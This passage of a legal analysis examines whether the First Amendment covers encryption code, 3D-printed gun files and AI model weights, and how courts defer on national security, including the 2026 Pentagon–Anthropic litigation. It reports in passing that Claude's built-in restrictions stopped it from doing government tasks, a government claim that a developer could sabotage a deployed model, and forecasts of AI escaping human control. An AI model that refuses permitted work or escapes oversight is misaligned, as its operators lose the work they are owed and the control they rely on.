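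The panel's order nonetheless went further than its reasoning. Patel had barred the government from applying its licensing rules to Bernstein's publication of encryption software and related devices and technology. The government asked the panel to exclude object code and physical products from that judgment. Fletcher accepted that Commerce would probably have regulated those items even if it could not license source code. But the rules covered source code, object code and physical products together, and she refused to rewrite them line by line, so the panel left Patel's whole judgment in place.

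The *Bernstein* panel neither protected object code nor excluded it from protection, though a reader could mistakenly believe it did one or the other. The Second Circuit extended First Amendment coverage to object code two years later in *Corley*, but whether model weights resemble object code is a separate question.

### The withdrawn opinion

In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel affirmed Bernstein's right to publish and struck down the export rules, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Decision by the 9th Circuit Court of Appeals* says. The opinion stood for less than five months, though people often cite *Bernstein* as the case that established a constitutional right to publish source code.

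On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger group and withdrew the panel opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). In January 2000, before any rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where to find it. The appeals court returned the case to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. No court issued a final ruling on whether the old or new rules were constitutional.

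Lawyers can still quote the panel's reasoning as persuasive, but no judge has to follow it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* instead calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech. Her decision fits that description better than the withdrawn opinion does. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and this one concerned rules that Commerce has since replaced.

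### Junger and the Sixth Circuit

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 Commerce told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it included the controlled software.

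The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled against Junger in 1998. Gwin considered encryption code "inherently functional" and thought most people export it to transfer a capability rather than an idea. He concluded that the First Amendment did not protect it.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, as the *Corley* court did the following year, and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court said that code's practical function should not remove this protection, and that courts should consider the function afterwards, when they decide whether the government may regulate the code. Another federal appeals court disagreed with this approach in 2026, in a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns.

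The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the encryption rules were lawful. Commerce had changed them after the oral argument, so the court told Gwin to examine the new version and decide whether Junger could challenge it as a whole. No final ruling followed. The court did say that national security can outweigh free speech under intermediate scrutiny, but that under *Turner*, the cable television case, the government must prove real harms and show that the restriction will reduce them "in a direct and material way." It found that the evidence so far did not settle whether the encryption rules met this test. Judge Richey had refused to consider that question in *Karn*.

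### A treaty-based licence for AI source code

Suppose Congress carried out an AI treaty by requiring a licence to publish source code for training a model on scattered computers, one of the methods MIRI's draft restricts. Federal trial judges in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee would have to treat the code as speech under *Junger*. Judges in New York would reach the same result under *Corley*. Judges in California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, could follow the reasoning in *Bernstein* but would not have to.

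The government would then argue that it is regulating what the code does, so intermediate scrutiny applies. *Karn* and *Junger* both support that argument. But officials in the encryption cases said they cared only about the software's function, whereas MIRI's draft is meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms. Challengers would quote Fletcher's comment that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment." Her opinion was withdrawn and the comment was not part of the panel's holding, but the government would still need to answer it.

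*Junger* is a better guide than *Karn* to the evidence the government would need, because it is a later decision by a higher court. Under *Junger*, the government would have to show what the published code would let people do that they could not already do. The President's judgment alone, which the government relied on in *Karn*, would not be enough.

Congress could fairly easily avoid the procedural faults of the encryption rules by writing clear criteria, a deadline and court review into the implementing statute. Relying on existing export law would be riskier, because the current 2018 statute still exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review. Olson advised the State Department in 1981 to seek clear authority from Congress for its controls on technical data, and the same advice would apply to an agency carrying out a treaty.

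A treaty could also strengthen the part of the law already most favourable to the government. Olson thought it was hard to compare exporters to criminal conspirators, because American law did not forbid a French company to make weapons in France, but he thought controls on the exporter were valid anyway. If an AI treaty required both countries to ban training runs above a certain size, an American who supplied code to help a foreign laboratory break the ban would look much more like a conspirator, though a professor who posted the same code for anyone to read would not.

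Export rules also let Americans share code with one another inside the United States, as long as no foreign national receives it. A treaty meant to stop a training method from spreading would have to restrict that sharing too, and the government could no longer argue, as it did in *Posey*, that the information is dangerous only abroad. None of the encryption suits tested a licence requirement for code that one American sends to another.

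## Files for 3D-printed guns: Defense Distributed

In 2013 the State Department applied its arms export rules to another kind of online file, designs for guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes access to firearms, had posted files that let anyone with a 3D printer make the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The resulting lawsuits have lasted more than a decade, and in 2026 they led an appeals court to hold that the First Amendment does not cover some computer code at all. Model weights raise the same difficulty as gun files, because most people download them to use in a machine rather than to read.

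### The State Department's demand and the refused injunction

On May 8, 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down its files while officials reviewed whether posting them required a licence. The department regarded posting technical data where foreigners could download it as an export. Americans could lawfully share the files among themselves and print the guns. The company removed the files and asked for a ruling. Nearly two years later, the department decided that most of the files needed a licence. By then other people had copied them to sites such as the Pirate Bay, where they remained.

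Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights nonprofit, sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the licence requirement until the case ended. A trial judge refused, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld that refusal by two votes to one in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). Judge Davis reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the company of its rights only until it won the case, whereas new files posted under a wrongly granted injunction would stay online "essentially forever." The majority therefore did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the licence requirement was a prior restraint.

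A judge could apply almost the same reasoning to model weights, since a developer cannot recall them after release either. The developer might then have to withhold a model for the whole lawsuit, however strong its First Amendment argument. Defense Distributed had waited more than three years when the Fifth Circuit ruled, and an AI model of that age would be obsolete. The Fifth Circuit also left the burden of proof on the publishers, which is hard to reconcile with *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, the online speech case, where the government bore that burden.

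Judge Edith Jones dissented, doubting that "export" in the arms statute included posting a file on an American website. She considered the licensing requirement content-based because files about jewellery or kitchen supplies needed no licence. Relying on *Boos v. Barry*, she reasoned that the government feared what foreign readers would do with the information, which is a direct effect of speech on its audience. She rejected the government's argument that the files produced guns "at the push of a button", because someone still had to supply the software, printer and materials, then assemble the parts and treat some of them with acetone, and she thought a design file differed from a blueprint only in degree.

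Jones also found the licensing procedure inadequate. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought doing so was "otherwise advisable," they routinely missed their own deadlines, and Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items they put on the weapons list. The *Bernstein* panel found similar faults in the encryption rules. The Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case (*On Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2017).

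### The settlement and the exception for gun files

In April 2018 the government asked the trial court to dismiss the suit, arguing that 3D-printed weapons threatened world peace and national security, but it settled later that month. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v United States Department of State* (2019), the State Department abandoned its earlier position, agreed to change the weapons list temporarily and promised a letter authorizing the company to publish. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the release, later ruling that the department had not given Congress the required notice or properly explained its reversal. If officials settled a similar suit by dropping a restriction that an AI treaty required, the United States could be in breach of the treaty without any court having ruled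 on the First Amendment.

In January 2020 the government moved export control of most civilian firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce exempts published information, so a gun file that anyone could download would normally have needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore made an exception, citing national security and foreign policy. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) keeps software or technology for producing a firearm, frame or receiver under export control if someone posts it online in a form "ready for insertion" into a printer or machine tool.

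A second group of states won an injunction that kept the files under the State Department's stricter rules. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the injunction in April 2021 in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), where Judge Nelson concluded that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the agencies' decisions under ordinary administrative law. The injunction ended on May 26, when Commerce took over the files, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021).

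An agency carrying out an AI treaty could copy this exception and apply it to weights that are ready to run. That rule would be easier to defend than the State Department's 2013 demand, because it would cover only files a machine can use, not published articles, drawings or unfinished designs. But the Ninth Circuit did not consider whether the exception complies with the First Amendment.

### New Jersey's statute and the files

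In July 2018, while the states were fighting the federal settlement, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing gun files for people in the state. That November, New Jersey passed a law making it a crime to distribute certain "digital instructions" to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files, and other code or instructions stored and displayed as a digital model, if they "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm or a component. Distribution includes publishing, displaying, advertising and offering, even for free. The offence is a second-degree crime, which carries five to ten years in prison.

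Defense Distributed calls everything on its site "digital firearms information." The site's computer-aided design (CAD) files let a user build and alter a model of an object on a screen, but they are not ready to print. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files do much the same but are ready to print. The site also offers text files and PDFs, including notes on assembling guns and on federal firearms law. In their complaint, the company and the foundation listed several other technical formats without explaining which were CAD or CAM files. They alleged that none of the files makes anything automatically: "They do not self-execute. They are mere information stores."

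Courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years about which should hear the case. In September 2023 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed it, but offered the plaintiffs a chance to add facts about what their code expressed. They declined and appealed, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

### The Third Circuit's test

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* without dissent on February 12, 2026. Judge Krause agreed with the encryption and DVD decisions that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that a court cannot assume coverage, because code always does something. Anyone claiming protection must identify the use of code that the law burdens and show that this use communicates ideas. The amendment does not cover "purely functional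 code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent."

To tell which code is expressive, a court should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it and who is meant to receive the message, such as another person or a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
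- what it communicates, if anything.

The court did not rank these factors or explain how many of them a publisher needs.

Krause relied on Orin Kerr, the law professor who had compared code to a padlock. Kerr also wrote that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, and nobody thinks this makes robbery speech. Krause applied the same reasoning to computers, noting that a law against distributing ransomware is not unconstitutional just because programmers wrote the ransomware. She also rejected the comparison between code and musical scores in *Junger*. She wrote that people always express something when they compose or play music, whereas code can carry out a purely inexpressive task.

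She found a closer comparison in aeronautical charts. In a 1991 case about a mushroom guide, the Ninth Circuit said that a chart is like a compass, a technical tool that pilots rely on, while a book is pure thought and expression. That comparison comes from product-liability law, which concerns whether people injured by a faulty chart can sue its publisher, and it does not establish that a state may criminalize publishing an accurate chart. Still, a government defending a limit on model weights would use the comparison, since people rely on a model's output without examining the weights.

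Defense Distributed also quoted the line from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause replied that this line was not part of the Supreme Court's holding. As a result, quoting it against a training cap will now do little to help AI developers in the three states.

Lawyers often cite *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* for the idea that "code is speech," but Krause read two of them more narrowly. In *Bernstein*, the judges had evidence that cryptographers used source code to state and test their ideas. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit made protection depend on who received the message. In its view, the First Amendment never protects a programmer's commands to a computer, but sometimes protects what a program conveys to an ordinary user. The court presumed that the amendment also covers code through which one programmer informs another.

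### Why the complaint failed and what the court left open

The plaintiffs had not explained which of their files New Jersey prohibited. A text file about the National Firearms Act cannot program a printer, so anyone may send it to people in the state. The complaint also mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, which, as far as the judges could tell, might have contained a history of the pistol. As for files that could program a printer, the plaintiffs had alleged only that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract." The court wanted facts about what the files contained, how people used them and what ideas they conveyed.

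The Third Circuit also rejected an argument that the words "may be used" made the statute too vague. New Jersey had specified the type of file and the task it must be able to perform, and a jury can decide whether a file meets that description. A ban on releasing the weights of models trained with more than a stated number of operations would survive a vagueness challenge more easily than MIRI's restriction on research that "dramatically" cuts computation.

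The judges did not decide whether gun files are speech. They said that CAD and CAM files may not fit the distinction between source code and object code, but they had too little information to go further. They also did not consider whether the statute was content-neutral, overbroad or a prior restraint, or what level of scrutiny applied.

Both sides have described the result in ways that suit them. Everytown Law's lawyers supported New Jersey in the case. Its *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) overstates the result, because a different publisher with a better complaint could bring the same challenge. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) more accurately blames "legal technicalities and perceived factual deficiencies," although the foundation had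 turned down the chance to supply the facts. Cody Wilson, who founded Defense Distributed, told Courthouse News that the ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question." The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April.

### Function before coverage or after it

In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit treated source code as speech and left its function to be considered when a court decides whether the government has justified the restriction. The Third Circuit considers function first, to decide whether the government must justify the restriction under the First Amendment at all. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Defense Distributed's lawyers Blackman and Flores (2026) call this a dispute about "doctrinal ordering."

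The order of analysis affects who has to prove what. Under *Junger*, someone who publishes source code can easily show that the First Amendment covers it, and the government must then justify its restriction with evidence. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the publisher must first describe the code's technical nature, users, purpose and message. If that description is inadequate, the publisher loses before the government has to justify the restriction.

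Two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, a federal judge in Florida called its approach persuasive. The judge denied temporary relief in a case about California's restrictions on gun files because the pleadings contained too few facts to apply the five factors. The plaintiffs' later filing, CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), names San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general as defendants.

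Blackman and Flores object that people who publish an unfamiliar technology may now need to provide expert-level detail before they can gather any evidence from the other side. They also point out that courts first treat threats and incitement as speech, despite their harmful effects, and then ask when the government may punish them. This second objection is weaker than the first because a threat works by influencing the person who hears it, whereas a printer can use a gun file without anyone reading it.

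The circuits do disagree, but less than the petition suggests. *Junger* concerned only source code, and the Sixth Circuit has never held that every file a computer can use is speech. The petition cites *Corley* as agreeing with *Junger*, but the Second Circuit's distinction between recipients also supports the Third Circuit's approach. The petition also cites *Green*, the case about digital locks, but the government did not dispute First Amendment coverage there. The clearest conflict is over source code that people use only to run a machine. The First Amendment would cover that code under *Junger* but might not under the Third Circuit's approach.

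### One upload of model weights under both rules

Suppose Congress carries out an AI treaty by making it a crime to publish the weights of any new model trained with more than 10^24 operations. A university laboratory has trained such a model and sues to establish its right to publish the weights, a Python program that loads and runs them, and a written report on the training. The two circuits would probably approach First Amendment coverage as follows.

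| File | Third Circuit | Sixth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | Covered as ordinary writing | Covered as ordinary writing |
| Python program | Covered if the laboratory shows an expressive use | Covered as source code |
| Weights | Covered only if the laboratory shows an expressive use of the weights themselves | Unsettled, because *Junger* concerned source code |

The hypothetical statute bans only the weights, so the laboratory could not win by pointing to the ideas in its report or its Python program. The laboratory would repeat Defense Distributed's mistake if its complaint described the upload as one body of "AI information".

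In a Philadelphia court, the government would first point to the technical nature of the weights, which no person wrote. It would then argue that most people download weights to run the model, so the communication is mainly from a person to a machine. The laboratory would need evidence of other uses, such as studying how a model stores facts or comparing two versions to see what further training changed. If it offered statements from researchers who do this work, and explained that it was releasing the weights so that others could check its report, it might well survive a motion to dismiss. A company that had advertised only its model's speed and test scores would have more trouble.

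Congress could make the laboratory's task harder by exempting the sharing of weights among researchers. The Third Circuit examines the particular use that a law burdens, and this exemption would remove the most expressive use from the statute. The statute would then mostly cover distribution to people who wanted to run the model.

In a Cincinnati courtroom, the laboratory would argue that under *Junger* a court can't deny a file First Amendment coverage because it is functional, and that scientists learn from one another's weights. The judge would have to extend *Junger* to accept this, because the Sixth Circuit relied on programmers' use of source code to communicate, and nobody writes in weights. If the judge did extend it, the government would have to produce the kind of evidence *Junger* requires. If the judge instead likened weights to unprotected machinery, as Mark and Scher do, the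 laboratory would lose at the same stage as in Philadelphia.

The laboratory could also argue that weights, like gun files, are "mere information stores" because they do nothing without separate software and hardware. The Third Circuit quoted this allegation about gun files but did not say how much it mattered. The argument may help AI developers less than it helps gun designers. Someone who downloads a Liberator file still has to print and assemble a pistol, while someone with suitable hardware can often run an open-weight model within minutes using free software.

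### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court on August 10, 2026 to review the ruling. They ask whether the New Jersey court could keep the case after the Fifth Circuit had held that a Texas judge was wrong to transfer it there. They also ask whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more," or covers such code only when it shows additional signs of expressiveness. The justices could take the case to settle the transfer dispute alone, and might then send it back to Texas without deciding the First Amendment question.

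New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Supreme Court's docket for No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the Court had already scheduled the petition for its private conference on October 9 when it requested a response on September 24. Such a request usually means that at least one justice wants to consider the petition more closely, though the Court still rejects most petitions that get one. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on November 25. The docket showed no new conference date in early December, and the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026* (2026) did not include the case in its summary of firearms petitions set for the conferences on December 11 and January 8.

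The complaint's weaknesses may make the justices reluctant to take the case. Even if they adopted the rule in *Junger*, they would not know which of the company's files New Jersey prohibits. The petitioners reply that the legal question is cleanly presented, and that lower courts could decide the level of scrutiny, prior restraint and overbreadth afterwards. A ruling in their favour would therefore not strike down New Jersey's statute or establish a right to publish weights.

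If the Court refuses to hear the case, the Third Circuit's test will still bind federal trial judges in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, but the Court will not have approved it. Judges in California, where many AI developers would sue, will remain free to follow either circuit.

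## Deference on national security: Humanitarian Law Project and TikTok

If a court decides that the First Amendment covers model weights or a research paper, the government has to justify restricting them. To defend an AI treaty, it would rely mostly on dangers that have not yet occurred. Judges have no intelligence service and little experience of diplomacy, so they often defer on national security and foreign policy, giving extra weight to how officials and Congress see the facts. The Supreme Court deferred in two important speech cases, *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) and *TikTok* (2025). In 2026, two lower courts disagreed about a security claim against the AI company Anthropic.

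### Teaching designated terrorist groups to use international law

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a group that the Secretary of State has designated as a foreign terrorist organization. Support includes weapons, money, training and expert advice. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human-rights group, wanted to train members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations for relief. Other plaintiffs wanted to teach the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka how to claim aid after the 2004 tsunami. The plaintiffs opposed violence but feared prosecution, so they sued before giving the training.

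The plaintiffs lost by six votes to three in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the government's argument that the law regulated conduct and needed to pass only the *O'Brien* test. The plaintiffs wanted to speak to the two groups, and whether they could do so depended on what they said, because the law prohibited teaching a "specific skill" but not sharing general knowledge. Roberts therefore applied a more demanding standard than *O'Brien*, though he never called it strict scrutiny.

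The government's evidence was thin for such a standard. Congress had found that these organizations were so tainted by their crimes that any contribution would help them commit more, and a State Department official supported that finding in an affidavit. Roberts reasoned that training for peaceful purposes could free resources for violence and give the groups legitimacy, which would help them recruit and raise money. He added that the PKK might open negotiations only to gain time to recover from setbacks. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, found no empirical evidence that teaching the groups to petition the United Nations would have these effects.

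The Court also considered relations with allies. Turkey, a NATO member, was fighting the PKK, and Roberts thought Turkey would react sharply if Americans helped the group, even with lawful activities. A government defending an AI treaty could make a similar argument about Americans who helped a foreign laboratory evade the agreement. But Turkey's reaction was only one of several harms the Court weighed, and the Court did not say that an ally's displeasure would be enough on its own to justify the restriction.

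Roberts wrote that officials trying to prevent harm in foreign affairs need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts give weight to their conclusions. That sentence is very useful to the government, but the ruling covered only support given to a designated group or in coordination with it. The plaintiffs could still praise the PKK, write in its favour and even join it. Roberts added that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to support for domestic organizations, or that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional even if the government showed that the speech benefited terrorists.

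This distinction between coordinated and independent speech resembles the one Theodore Olson drew for export licences in 1981, and it would divide AI researchers the same way. Even to prohibit training a foreign laboratory's engineers to break the treaty, Congress would probably need to create a procedure for designating such laboratories, and the government would have to explain why they should be treated similarly to groups with a long record of killing people.

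### What the Court assumed about TikTok

The Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users. In 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of it. The company and a group of users sued. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent, a week after hearing the case.

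The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law had to satisfy the First Amendment. The statute regulated a foreign company's control of an app, not what users posted, but it could close a platform millions of people used to speak. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the amendment applied. Because the majority only assumed this, neither AI developers nor the government can cite *TikTok* as a holding on whether the amendment covers limits on who may control an algorithm.

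The government said it wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data through the app and from secretly manipulating which videos they saw. The concern about data had nothing to do with what the videos said, so the Court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. The law named TikTok, and courts are often suspicious of laws that single out one speaker. But the Court accepted that the app's size and its exposure to a foreign adversary's control justified special treatment, much as cable companies' power over broadcasters had in *Turner*.

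The Court upheld the law because of the data concern. The challengers argued that the concern about manipulation was based on content, which would have required strict scrutiny. The Court avoided that dispute by finding that Congress would have passed the law solely to protect data. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content-neutral, observing that what one person considers covert manipulation may be editorial discretion to another.

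TikTok also argued that China was unlikely to obtain data through the company, because China had better ways to spy. The Court answered that even if China had not yet obtained data this way, the government could reasonably infer from substantial evidence that it might. China had spent years gathering data on Americans, Chinese law could compel ByteDance to cooperate, and the app collected information such as users' contacts. The justices considered only the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed. They also stressed that the ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at another speaker would need a separate inquiry.

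### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Their contracts barred them from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly for limits on military AI.

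On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei published a refusal on February 26. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label for suppliers who might sabotage or tamper with government systems. Because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts.

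On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without that speech.

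Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric," and the Pentagon had complained in its memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance during that time. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the disagreement became public.

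### How Lin tested the security claim

The government's whole security analysis was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government produced no contrary evidence. It argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden flaw, but conceded that this risk was no greater for Claude than for any other opaque AI model. The government distinguished Anthropic by citing a lack of "trust."

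Lin called the danger hypothetical, and the government's own conduct also contradicted it. Days before the blacklisting, Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Just after it, a senior Pentagon official told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The punishment also went far beyond the supposed risk, since it covered agencies with no role in national security and contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

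Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but she quoted *Humanitarian Law Project* for the rule that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." She also distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in the talking points issued with it. That order had a legitimate basis in national security and contained no retaliatory language. A court could therefore uphold a restriction in an AI treaty despite some careless remarks by officials about its critics, if the restriction had a real security basis.

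Lin permanently blocked the designation, but MeriTalk reported that she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. The government had already appealed her preliminary March order to the Ninth Circuit (Mealey's, *Department Of War Appeals Injunction Over Anthropic Supply Chain Designation*, 2026). The day after the August ruling, Whitford noted that further appeals were possible (*US judge's forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word*, 2026).

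### The opposite result in Washington

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation then under way. Lin had considered one of the refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

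Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he disagreed about what caused the exclusion. In the passage of the opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026, and acted only when the company refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the free-speech question.

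The two courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic, which are much harder to explain as a dispute over one contract term. But the courts also drew different conclusions about the designation itself from much the same events. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

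The Washington ruling gives less support to speech restrictions than its result suggests. Katsas found that the Pentagon had not punished Anthropic for speaking, so he did not hold that a security danger justified such punishment. The government was also choosing a supplier, and it has more freedom to do that than to tell private people what they may publish. Just Security sensibly argues that courts have good reason to defer to a military judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but not when officials use a security label to punish advocacy.

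### What an AI treaty's defenders would have to prove

The government would need to identify a particular danger and explain how the restricted activity leads to it. A general claim that advanced AI is dangerous would not be enough. In *TikTok*, the government could describe how data might pass from a user's phone to a Chinese company and then to Chinese intelligence. For a training cap, it would have to connect the number of operations to abilities that could cause serious harm, though it would not have to prove that disaster is certain.

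Congress should assemble this evidence before it passes the implementing statute. A court could defer to hearings and test results, but a short memo written after the decision would look like an excuse. Some of the evidence, such as intelligence about another country's laboratories, might be secret. The justices relied on the public record in *TikTok*, which suggests that the government's public evidence should be strong enough to justify the statute without the secret evidence. As in *O Centro*, a general interest in complying with the treaty would not be enough.

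The government would also have to show that it is trying to prevent this danger rather than silence a view. A numerical cap helps the government's case because it applies to the treaty's supporters and critics alike. Courts rarely strike down a statute because of what individual legislators said about it, and the Supreme Court refused to do so in *O'Brien*. But they do examine officials' motives when someone claims retaliation. If the agency refused a laboratory a training licence a week after the laboratory's director called the treaty a fraud, the laboratory could bring much the same claim as Anthropic. The agency would then need technical reasons for the refusal that it had also applied to other laboratories.

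Inconsistent conduct could undermine even a sincere security claim. If officials told a judge that any model above the cap threatened humanity while the Pentagon was trying to buy one, challengers would use the attempted purchase against the government, as Anthropic used the government's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. The justices in *TikTok* did not face this problem because President Trump began postponing enforcement of the law only after they had upheld it.

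### Forecasts of a danger that has not occurred

In both cases, the Supreme Court accepted the government's predictions of harm without requiring proof that a PKK member had misused training in international law or that China had taken data from TikTok. Under *TikTok*, a court reviewing a content-neutral cap on AI training would ask whether the government's prediction was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The prediction could meet that standard even if experts disagreed about AI risk.

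Yet both forecasts extrapolated from past conduct. The PKK's insurgency had already killed thousands of people, and China had already gathered data on Americans by other means. A forecast that a superintelligence could escape human control involves a system nobody has built. The government could support that forecast with evidence of smaller failures in existing models, but challengers would dispute whether anything about a much more capable model can be inferred from them.

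The government's forecast of harm would face a harder test if it were used to justify a ban on publishing research. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children by citing the legislature's prediction that the games caused harm. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and refused to defer to that prediction, explaining that *Turner* had allowed such deference only because the cable rules were content-neutral. California had to prove a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and the competing psychological studies it relied on did not prove one. Courts apply an even stricter test when the government tries to stop a publication in advance.

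The government would answer that the Court in *Humanitarian Law Project* deferred to the government's predictions even though the law restricted speech based on its content. That answer may be stronger if the danger comes from abroad. If American papers would help a hostile government's laboratory, the case concerns foreign affairs, where the Court has been most willing to trust officials. If the fear is that a California company will lose control of its own model, a treaty does not by itself make the danger foreign, and a court might well follow *Brown*.

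Under Lin's ruling, the government could still rely on forecasts. The one she rejected depended on Anthropic having access to deployed models, which it did not have, and the government's own dealings with the company contradicted the forecast. A forecast about AI could fail the same way if, for example, it assumed that a published method would let small groups build a dangerous model, but uncontested evidence showed that they would still lack the necessary chips.

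## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's blacklist in court, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of the company's models. The order was in force for eighteen days in June 2026, and no court ruled on it. A President could use the same powers to put an AI agreement into effect quickly, although this order did not carry out a treaty.

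### The 2025 control on model weights

Commerce had tried a more conventional control in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to its list of controlled exports for the first time, as entry 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, a hundred times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

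Exporters would need a licence for every destination. National Law Review reported that BIS planned to presume approval for favoured countries and refusal for the rest. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also applied the control to weights that companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export rules.

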